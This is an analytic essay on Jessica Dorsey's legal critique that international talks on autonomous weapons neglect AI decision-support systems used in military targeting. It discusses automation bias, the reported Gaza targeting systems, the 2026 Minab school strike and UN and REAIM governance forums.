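# Jessica Dorsey's critique of the autonomous weapons debate: the case for governing AI decision support in targeting

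## Dorsey's argument and the background it needs

Jessica Dorsey is an international lawyer who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence to choose what to attack. Since 2013, diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without a person stepping in. Dorsey argues that these talks have neglected AI decision-support systems, which armed forces already use in war. This software analyses data and gives military staff information or recommendations, such as proposed targets. Governments have worried less about it because a person still decides on each strike. Dorsey doubts that this human decision protects civilians as well as governments assume, because software can propose targets faster than staff can check them, and people under pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends. She wants states to discuss and regulate decision support in its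 own right. She has done much of this work with others, chiefly Marta Bo, a researcher at the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague. *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) is an early statement of the argument.

Dorsey is an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, where she co-directs the research platform Realities of Algorithmic Warfare. She has worked on the law of drone warfare for more than 15 years and sits on the executive board of Airwars, which records civilian casualties. She is also managing editor of Opinio Juris, an international law blog that has published several of her pieces on decision support, and an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. Her commission membership makes her a participant as well as a critic, because the commission is one of the bodies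 that could take up her proposals.

### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. It compares sensor data with a preprogrammed target profile and strikes when the two match. It does not have to use AI, and some definitions include landmines.

A decision-support system can filter and flag data, forecast enemy movements or recommend a course of action, and some systems do all of these, but it does not apply force. Armed forces had computerised decision aids long before the current wave of AI. The newer systems use machine learning and large language models, which can combine drone footage, intercepted calls and informants' reports into a single output. Dorsey writes about these newer systems, usually abbreviating them to AI-DSS.

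Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that its enemy has hidden near a village. In the autonomous version, an officer sends an armed drone to circle over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with the profile of a launcher in its memory. The drone's camera picks up a long shape under a tarpaulin, the software finds a match, and the drone dives without anyone on the officer's side having looked at the shape. In the decision-support version, software at headquarters processes a week of footage and phone records overnight and puts a barn at the edge of the village near the top of a list of suspected launcher sites. An analyst opens the entry, a commander approves it, and a pilot bombs the barn.

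Suppose the machine is wrong in both cases, and the long shape is a load of irrigation pipe and the barn shelters a family. The drone's mistake leads to an explosion with no further step, while the software's mistake hurts nobody unless the analyst and the commander accept it. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call the risk direct for autonomous weapons and, in principle, indirect for decision support. The family's safety depends on the analyst and the commander being ready to question the list, and Dorsey's argument is about how far one can count on them to do so.

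The same equipment can count as an autonomous weapon or as decision support. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system it is, and they suggest that policymakers look at how tasks shift between human and machine during an operation. Bo and Dorsey add that a force could simply reprogram some decision-support systems for semi-autonomous use. Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI comparison has links to Dorsey, since her co-author Bo also holds a post at the institute and they thank both women for comments. Even so, Blanchard and Bruun don't go as far as Dorsey does. They think the similarities and differences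 could justify treating the two kinds of system together, separately, or with no special process for decision support at all.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The discussions that Dorsey finds too narrow take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In 2013, the treaty's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which first met in November 2017, as Lawfare reported. Between 80 and 100 governments usually take part, including the major military powers. A former member of the US delegation explains in Just Security's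 *What to Watch for at This Week’s Pivotal International Meeting* that the group adopts only language that every participating state accepts.

After ten years the group had still not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, but it had a working one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition covers systems with or without AI, including those whose target parameters an operator set beforehand and those used in ways that kill nobody, such as destroying equipment.

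The word "engage" matters most to Dorsey's argument. A November 2024 draft had read "identify and/or select, and engage", which required only one of the first two tasks but still required the last. Software that identifies a barn, selects it from among hundreds of buildings and leaves the bombing to a pilot falls outside both versions. The group can therefore spend its time on a fairly simple device with no AI in it, while the AI that drew up the day's target list is outside its remit. In the 2025 draft, delegates also called for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, even when there is contrary evidence. Yet it requires a person reading the output, which is the normal situation with decision support.

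One reason for the narrow scope is that delegates already found autonomous weapons hard to define. An autonomous weapon is a set of capabilities more than a particular object, and its sensors, computers and communications links may be far from any munition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has pressed for a treaty, called the draft definition "workable" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states not to reduce its scope. It proposed two substantive additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit on the kinds of object that such weapons may attack, but neither would cover decision support. The expert group's chair later told a preparatory committee at the United Nations that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

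Bo and Dorsey speak of the "unregulation" of decision support because few rules address the software that proposes attacks. They accept that international humanitarian law, which governs attacks and other conduct in armed conflict, applies whenever an armed force uses this software. But they argue that the software does not fit squarely under the rules on weapons and on means and methods of warfare. It is also hard to single out because much of it has civilian uses. For example, the facial recognition that unlocks a phone can also help to find a person in a war zone.

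### How a target moves from list to strike

US and NATO forces use the joint targeting cycle to choose, approve, strike and assess targets. It has six phases, and staff may repeat them or work on several at once. The barn would pass through them roughly as follows.

1. **End state and commander's objectives.** Commanders settle what the operation should achieve, here an end to rocket fire from the district. Blanchard and Bruun think that meaningful AI support at this level is still more of an aspiration than a reality.
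2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Staff identify possible targets, verify them and rank them. The barn gets onto the list here. Armed forces reportedly already use software for this work, for example to flag a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Staff compare the available weapons and estimate what each would do, including to the neighbours. One US company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition, and some commentators hope that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm.
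4. **Force assignment.** The command commits particular aircraft, artillery or other means to the target.
5. **Mission execution.** The force carries out the attack and has to make sure that it remains lawful. Decision support can help to track the target: one Israeli system reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reached a given place. Autonomous weapons operate in this phase alone.
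6. **Assessment.** Staff work out what the strike did and carry the lessons into the next round. Software can help to estimate the damage.

Dorsey places the reported uses chiefly in phases 2, 3 and 5. The evidence is uneven because it comes largely from press reports and companies' advertising, and armed forces disclose little about how their systems work. The spread across phases is important to her case because software can influence the decision in phase 4, even though that step can look purely human. By the time a commander commits an aircraft, software may have picked the barn out of several hundred buildings and estimated how many people the bomb would hurt. The commander can remove the barn from the list, but will not easily notice a building that the software ranked too low to appear.

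In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) frame their argument around that cycle. Forces carry out legal checks during its phases, as part of verifying targets and choosing weapons. Software that takes over some of that work can therefore constrain human involvement in a legally significant decision, even if a person gives final approval.

### Three legal rules and their order

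The checks come from three rules of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also forbids them to treat a wide area as a single target merely because it contains several military objectives. Precautions in attack require those who plan a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. A related duty requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Whether harm is "excessive" depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time with the information reasonably available, not on a formula.

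Dorsey holds that these rules apply in order. Planners owe civilians constant care from the start and must take every feasible precaution. Proportionality is a final safeguard, which they assess only if some civilian harm still looks unavoidable after those precautions.

If the barn really does hold a launcher and a family lives next door, planners who follow Dorsey's order first confirm that the launcher is still there. Then they ask whether they could wait until the family goes out or use a smaller bomb. If the smaller bomb would spare the house, nobody has to weigh the family against the launcher. Planners who begin with proportionality may wrongly attack with the family at home, reasoning that the launcher is so valuable that three or four deaths would not be excessive.

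Her concern predates AI. In 2011 the United States introduced "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths that a commander could accept before having to ask a superior. Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, has explained that these values were meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command and never defined what the law allows. Dorsey acknowledges that purpose but thinks a number set in advance still anchors people's judgement and makes a certain level of civilian deaths look routine. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018, but she expects software that works in numbers to strengthen the same habit.

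The order is an interpretation that some scholars and practitioners share. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the proportionality test in both its ban on indiscriminate attacks and its article on precautions, so the treaty does not present the two rules as separate stages. Dorsey herself says that planners must keep reassessing precautions while they weigh proportionality, and that the principles are equal in rank. Her sequence is best read as a claim about where planners should put their effort first. That matters for decision support because verification takes time, and armed forces adopt the software largely to save time.

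### Her writings on decision support, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Bo and Dorsey drew on reports of Israel's use of decision-support software in Gaza to argue that speed and scale leave little room for human judgement. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note published by GC REAIM in May 2025, examined how decision support affects a commander's assessment of proportionality. Dorsey and Bo's article on the targeting cycle, published in June 2025, concentrates on precautions.

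Dorsey has since written with more co-authors. Opinio Juris' *AI-enabled decision support systems Tag* lists two posts on the subject that she wrote with the political theorist Elke Schwarz, the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode, the engineering scholar Zena Assaad and Neil Renic. The site's *AI-DSS Tag* lists another post by Dorsey, Assaad, Schwarz and Bode, who all belong to an independent advisory board on legal reviews.

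On 17 July 2026, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute, and Dorsey published *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, which traced the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence moving through fast targeting systems. By late August, Dorsey had also published a post with Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, about a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and an AI company.

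## Why a human decision-maker may not be enough

Dorsey and her co-authors argue that the person who approves a strike is approving what the software has put on the screen, in whatever time the software's pace allows. In the barn example, the analyst opens an entry near the top of a list and finds an address, a summary of the evidence and perhaps a score. She does not see the raw footage or its date unless she looks for them. Dorsey and Bo therefore reject the common view that such software is benign because it only assists people. Some steps in their argument have better evidence than others.

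### How software can weaken human judgement

Armed forces want to decide faster than their enemies, which military writers call getting through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) first. Bo and Dorsey cite critics who think the idea suits air combat but not fighting in a city, where waiting often lets staff see more and find other options. Waiting can also mean losing the target, since a rocket launcher can drive away.

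Speed becomes a bigger problem when the number of targets grows. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check one target properly. Checking a hundred new targets a day then takes 200 hours, or 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With only five analysts, each target gets 24 minutes. So the software reduces the time for human judgement only if the force acts on more targets without adding people to check them. Dorsey expects forces to do that, because they want the software largely to save time. Bo and Dorsey add that people tend to act even when holding back would turn out better, so a long list of targets tends to lead to more strikes.

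A human decision-maker may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. According to research that Bo and Dorsey cite, this tendency is stronger when people are under stress, short of time and facing a complex problem. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) gives the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, whose combat system marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet in 1988. The crew shot it down despite contrary data, and 290 people died. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed staff. The two explanations are compatible, because pressure may have led the crew to trust the icon, but it is hard to say how much the display was to blame.

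Anchoring is a different bias, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. If software estimates that bombing the barn will kill four neighbours, a commander tends to keep their own estimate close to four, even after hearing that the neighbours have taken in relatives. A ranking can have the same effect by making the first name on a list look more important than it is. Dorsey also regards the American cut-off values as anchors. They reportedly ranged from zero to 30 expected deaths.

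Dorsey traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, when the US military measured its progress village by village with data that were partly subjective and sometimes manipulated. Later American software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, but often left out secondary explosions and other knock-on effects. A commander judging proportionality has to consider those effects, so an estimate that omits them can look exact and still be too low. She also fears, though this is still a prediction, that the acceptable level of harm will creep upward as the harm commanders accept in one round of targeting feeds into the estimates for the next.

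Dorsey's last worry is loss of skill. A commander who follows AI recommendations for years may no longer be able to judge a target without them. Her evidence is one medical study, which found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. The same could well happen to targeting staff, but the comparison with medicine is only an analogy.

### The evidence from Gaza

Bo and Dorsey's 2024 argument drew on reports about three systems used in Gaza, chiefly from +972 Magazine. The Gospel proposed buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender flagged people as suspected militants. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a flagged man had entered his family home.

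According to +972, the Israeli military used to produce 50 targets a year, while the Gospel could produce more than 100 a day, over 700 times the earlier rate. But this compares what staff once produced with what a machine can produce, and it doesn't show how many of the new targets anyone checked or struck.

Abraham (2024) interviewed anonymous intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, published in +972. One of them described staff as a "rubber stamp" and said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (excerpted in Longreads). That check would not catch a man whom Lavender had flagged by mistake.

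The officers also said that the military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking Hamas member and hundreds for a senior commander. It usually chose unguided bombs for junior targets. People set those policies, and the software did not require them. That makes it hard to test Dorsey's argument against Gaza, because an army with the same policies and no AI would also have killed many civilians. The software plausibly added a supply of names that never ran out. One officer said that whenever staff called off an attack, another 36,000 targets were waiting.

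The Israeli military describes its procedures differently. It says standing orders govern the use of AI systems and confine them to gathering intelligence in the early stages of developing a target. Other staff then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. The military also says a commander has to start from the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted communications, and then apply professional judgement. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully judge the competing claims unless the military opens its systems to them. It nonetheless concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

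Both accounts could be partly true. Lawyers may have reviewed each planned strike while relying on an identification that somebody had approved in 20 seconds. If so, their review would have added little protection against the mistake that matters most here, attacking the wrong person.

### What 90% accuracy means

Bo and Dorsey also cite reports that the Israeli systems were accurate 90% of the time. They infer that the military knew in advance that one in ten targets would not be legitimate. The validity of that inference depends on what the 90% measures.

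Imagine a territory of 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier gets 90% of the fighters right and 90% of the civilians right. It produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 124,000 people the classifier flags, 97,000 (78%) are civilians and therefore wrong targets, even though the classifier is 90% accurate in an ordinary sense. Civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to one, so even a small error rate among civilians produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

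The inference of one in ten holds only if 90% is the share of flagged people who are fighters. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's article in +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had already selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then authorised sweeping use of the lists. Since the sample came from flagged people, Bo and Dorsey read the figure roughly correctly, and the 78% in the example doesn't apply to Lavender.

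The true share of unlawful targets could be above one in ten, because affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than being a lawful target. Hamas also ran a civil administration, and its clerks were civilians. The figure would also change if operators later lowered the score at which Lavender flagged someone. Even at one in ten, a list of 36,000 names would contain 3,600 mistakes, and a reviewer who checks only the target's sex would find few of them.

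### Whether people would do worse

Whether Lavender's 10% error rate is high depends on how often people make the same mistakes without software. According to Crootof, experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. If analysts working without software would have misidentified 20% of people, Lavender's lists would have been an improvement.

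Woodcock and Dorsey reply that the question is badly posed, because people and software produce the result together. Klaudia Klonowska and Woodcock had developed this point in a book chapter, which the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises. They argue that asking whether humans or AI perform better hides how software changes the work, and that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations about real wars.

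They are right about what to compare, but a stronger version of the objection remains. One could give the same targets to analysts with and without the software and count the mistakes. If those with the software made clearly fewer under wartime pressure, much of Dorsey's case would weaken. The public numbers don't come from such a test. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven, the main American targeting platform, at about 60% accuracy in identifying objects, against 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those results are for the software working alone, and they are too old to be much evidence about current models.

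Better accuracy might also come with more strikes, and so more mistakes. A force that carries out 100 strikes and gets 10% wrong makes ten mistakes. If software halves the error rate but the force strikes 1,000 times, it makes 50. Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a professor of human rights law at Queen's University Belfast, focus on this expansion in an article for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, which they outline in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They use "warification" to mean warring parties stretching the law so that more people, places and technologies become acceptable parts of war. They point out that a strike counts as precise if it hits the intended building, even if the building is a school. They think AI is likely to bring more targets, but not necessarily more accurate targeting.

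To support this, they cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran and ask why the toll is so high if the systems are so precise. Answering that also requires knowing how many civilians a campaign of similar size would have killed without AI.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards compound and had once been part of it, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Satellite images showed the school's painted walls and sports fields.

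Woodcock and Dorsey argue that false information about the school was already in an American database of potential targets, and that AI helped turn it into a strike before anyone verified it. They do not claim that AI mistook the school for a barracks. Analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier. In a documentary, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years, that many records had gone unreviewed for longer, and that managers accepted this.

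The authors also worry that if very fast targeting becomes normal, courts and armed forces may come to accept skipped checks as what a reasonable commander would do.

The software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets and weapons. It uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

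To show the pace of targeting, Woodcock and Dorsey write that forces reportedly engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The 5,000 figure is probably not a count of targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) estimates that the United States, Israel and their allies fired 5,197 munitions in that time. That total includes interceptors fired at incoming weapons rather than at targets in Iran, among them 943 Patriot missiles. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said American forces had struck 5,000 targets in ten days, according to Sandboxx's *American and Israeli forces have struck more than 6400 targets across Iran*.

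The figure of 2,000 targets comes from a US government brief defending the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Government lawyers wrote that Maven had "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026). Enabling a strike may involve much less than generating the target. Dorsey's publications differ on a third figure, 1,000 targets an hour. She and Moffett write that US Central Command claimed to have reached this rate already, while she and Woodcock call it an ambition.

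The corrected number, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, is still large, at about one target every three minutes. But it measures how fast US forces struck, and they may have chosen many of the targets long before. On the first day they worked from Central Command's long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

This matters for Minab because the compound was probably on that list. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the people who compile target lists over many years, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet for the school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding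 the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo judged Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause and called human error the key factor. She noted that such platforms can warn users about old data, and argued that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

Both of those assessments date from March. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays those findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, whose headline mentions only AI of these causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

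The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. Lawmakers have said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that the command held on to it (KEYT). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

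Crootof thinks blaming AI would be a mistake even if it played a part. The Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under the Biden administration, then eliminated those positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She thinks these cuts explain Minab better than any software does. The database's history supports her. The false entry stayed in it for about ten years, during which nobody had to approve a thousand strikes in a day, so more time would not have helped unless somebody had used it to check the entry.

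Crootof's view is closer to Dorsey's than her title suggests. She agrees that AI can spread bad data faster and that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem. Woodcock and Dorsey, in turn, describe neglected records and managers who tolerated the neglect. They add that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last days before the strike, and that if AI replaced or shortened that review, it removed the last chance to notice the school. The leaked findings give this claim some support, but they do not show which check the staff skipped.

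### Whether the criticism carries over

Dorsey uses Gaza and Minab to support a single argument about decision support, although the systems differ greatly. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of generalization in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They sort military AI by task, separating software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and argue that criticism of one type will not always apply to another.

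Part of Dorsey's case fails that test. Lavender's error rate is not evidence about Minab, where the problem began with an old record rather than a wrong guess about a person. Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that language models produce made-up facts, but nobody has shown that one did so about the school.

The argument about the reviewer carries over better, because in both cases someone had to notice that an entry was wrong. An officer reviewing a name from Lavender needed to know why the software had flagged that man, and could not find out in 20 seconds. In Minab, someone checking the entry would have needed only a recent satellite photograph.

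## Which forum should deal with decision support

Governments could agree on how much checking a person must do before approving a target that software has proposed. Dorsey and her co-authors object that no international body is responsible for working this out. Autonomous weapons have had their own UN process for a decade. Several forums discuss decision support, but it is not the main subject of any of them.

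Dorsey, Bo, Bode and Schwarz made this argument most fully in a 2025 submission to the UN, which the Asser Institute has put online. They blame the gap on governments' faith in human review, on military secrecy and on a failure to examine thoroughly how staff use the software. They asked for more attention to the subject in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and in GC REAIM, of which Dorsey and Bode are members.

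### The case for leaving the CCW group alone

A simpler solution would be to add decision support to the agenda of the CCW expert group. In April 2024, Bo and Dorsey advised against this because they feared it might thwart regulatory progress in various forums. They thought the First Committee could take the lead in drafting a regulatory framework, and that the REAIM summit in Seoul that September could draw attention to the issue. Their caution made sense because the group was still struggling with its own definition, and adding a large class of software would have given reluctant governments another reason to delay.

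Blanchard and Bruun report that some people think decision support already falls within the group's mandate, so its scope would not need widening. The mandate's wording gives that view some support. In 2023 the treaty's parties told the group to formulate measures on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Software that finds targets for an officer but could later guide a drone is arguably a technology "in the area". But the group's working definition covers only systems that engage targets. A government could raise decision support under the mandate, but it would probably have to reopen the definition to get any rules on it.

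Keeping the subjects apart also has a drawback that Bo and Dorsey did not discuss in 2024. Suppose a new treaty forbids a drone to attack a suspected rocket launcher by itself. An army could comply by having an operator press "approve" two seconds after the software finds a match. The drone would then fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and only the general law of armed conflict would apply to it. Separate forums for autonomous weapons and decision support would have to draw the boundary between them in the same place to avoid leaving a gap. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warns that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider ones on military AI.

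The group's recent results make the fear of losing progress less persuasive than it was in 2024. By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the group's final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

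The decision to open those negotiations lay with the CCW review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well, while the United States also worked to weaken the text. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The 2028 target date remained, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Schwarz, one of Dorsey's co-authors on the UN submission, called the result a "damp squib" and said it put the viability of the whole negotiating framework in doubt.

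Løvold mentions no proposal to add decision support to the talks. If they achieved this little on autonomous weapons alone, a wider agenda might not have done much harm. But the outcome also provides a better argument for Bo and Dorsey's advice than the one they gave. The CCW works by consensus, so the United States could veto rules for Maven there.

### What the General Assembly has done

The other forums differ from the CCW in who takes part and in how they reach decisions:

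| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Autonomous weapons, among other weapons | 128 treaty parties; others may attend the expert group | Consensus |
| General Assembly, including its First Committee | Disarmament and security in general | All UN members | Majority vote |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Recommendations on disarmament | All UN members | Consensus |
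| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | States other than Russia, with companies and researchers | Each state chooses whether to sign |

The General Assembly can adopt a text over American or Russian objections, but it cannot make either country comply, and any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

Eight months after Bo and Dorsey's post, the UN General Assembly did roughly what they had called for in Resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, which dealt with military AI beyond weapon systems. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a policy road map from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that multilateral discussions had until recently been limited to AI's relation to autonomous weapons. This is good support for Dorsey's account of the earlier years because it comes from inside the UN system.

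The resolution also led the UN to ask for outside views, and the 2025 submission was a reply. The Assembly had therefore already taken up decision support when Dorsey and her colleagues wrote that the subject had no platform comparable to the CCW. They were still right about rule-making, because the CCW group met year after year with instructions to produce a text, while the Assembly had only asked for written comments.

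The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and a factual summary, which the office would send to the First Committee. The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices and says it was meant to address the growing use of AI in military targeting and decision-making tools.

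Human Rights Watch's briefing for that meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), is largely about decision support. It leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty, and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It also makes a legal argument that fits Dorsey's concern about speed. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the time available, but the organisation argues that a force cannot use a shortage of time as an excuse for failing to check if it created that shortage by choosing a very fast system.

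States did discuss decision support in Geneva, but the meeting was mainly about process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Most states wanted a new UN forum open to everyone, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted it to focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

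The choice of topics would matter a great deal to Dorsey, because "AI in the military domain" includes software that schedules aircraft maintenance as well as software that proposes targets. A working group with such a broad title could meet for years and spend very little time on decision support. Human Rights Watch therefore urged governments to start with the uses of greatest humanitarian concern.

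The largest military powers disagree about whether such a group should exist. Just Security reports that the United States voted against resolution 80/58 and did not attend the Geneva meeting, having argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. Russia also voted against the resolution but attended. It said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. The commission had been unable to meet formally that year because the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies. China voted in favour and supported a new process, but it will probably be wary of quick limits because it is a military power with advanced AI.

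Just Security's analysis suggests that a promise of consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to join. It appeared in July, four months before the review conference showed how Russia could use a consensus rule. A working group that required consensus would have the same weakness as the CCW, so Dorsey would have little reason to prefer it to the CCW.

Timing was another difficulty, because the First Committee met in October, a month before the review conference, and many governments wanted to know what would happen to the CCW group before they created anything new. That autumn, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee does not appear to have set up a working group on military AI more widely. If the wait for the CCW was the reason, the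 debate on autonomous weapons did delay work on military AI, though through scheduling rather than indifference.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has also started a forum on military AI. Its head, Robin Geiss, announced it in October as a gathering of "actors from every relevant sector", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He was vague about what it would do. The forum belongs to a new centre that, he said, receives money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so it may reach governments that disagree about every other venue. But the institute does research and cannot make law, and the guidelines it is preparing for companies are voluntary.

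A speech by UN Secretary-General António Guterres shows that much of Dorsey's complaint still holds. On 24 November he told the Security Council that algorithms were reportedly shaping life-and-death decisions "from intelligence gathering to target selection", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was describing decision support, but the arms treaty he urged states to negotiate was on lethal autonomous weapons.

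### REAIM and its commission

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits partly to broaden the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, so diplomats have been able to raise decision support there since the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. But the summits can deliver little. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which was not binding.

Support was lower at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations. The United States did not sign. There is also a count of 39, which may include countries that signed after the summit closed. Dorsey took part in a panel in A Coruña, but there seems to be no public record of what she said.

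The signatories agreed that governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail, and that forces should document their decisions so that others can trace who is accountable for the use of automated weapon systems. Documentation would be useful for decision support too. In the barn example, a good record would show what the software showed the analyst and how long she looked at it, information that is missing from the public accounts of Gaza and Minab. This would help investigators after the bombing without giving the analyst any more time to make her decision.

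Human Rights Watch criticizes the REAIM texts for their abstract language about "responsibility". It fears that this vagueness obscures states' existing duties under international law and where new rules are needed. Under such language, a government can endorse the responsible use of decision support and still leave an officer 20 seconds per target.

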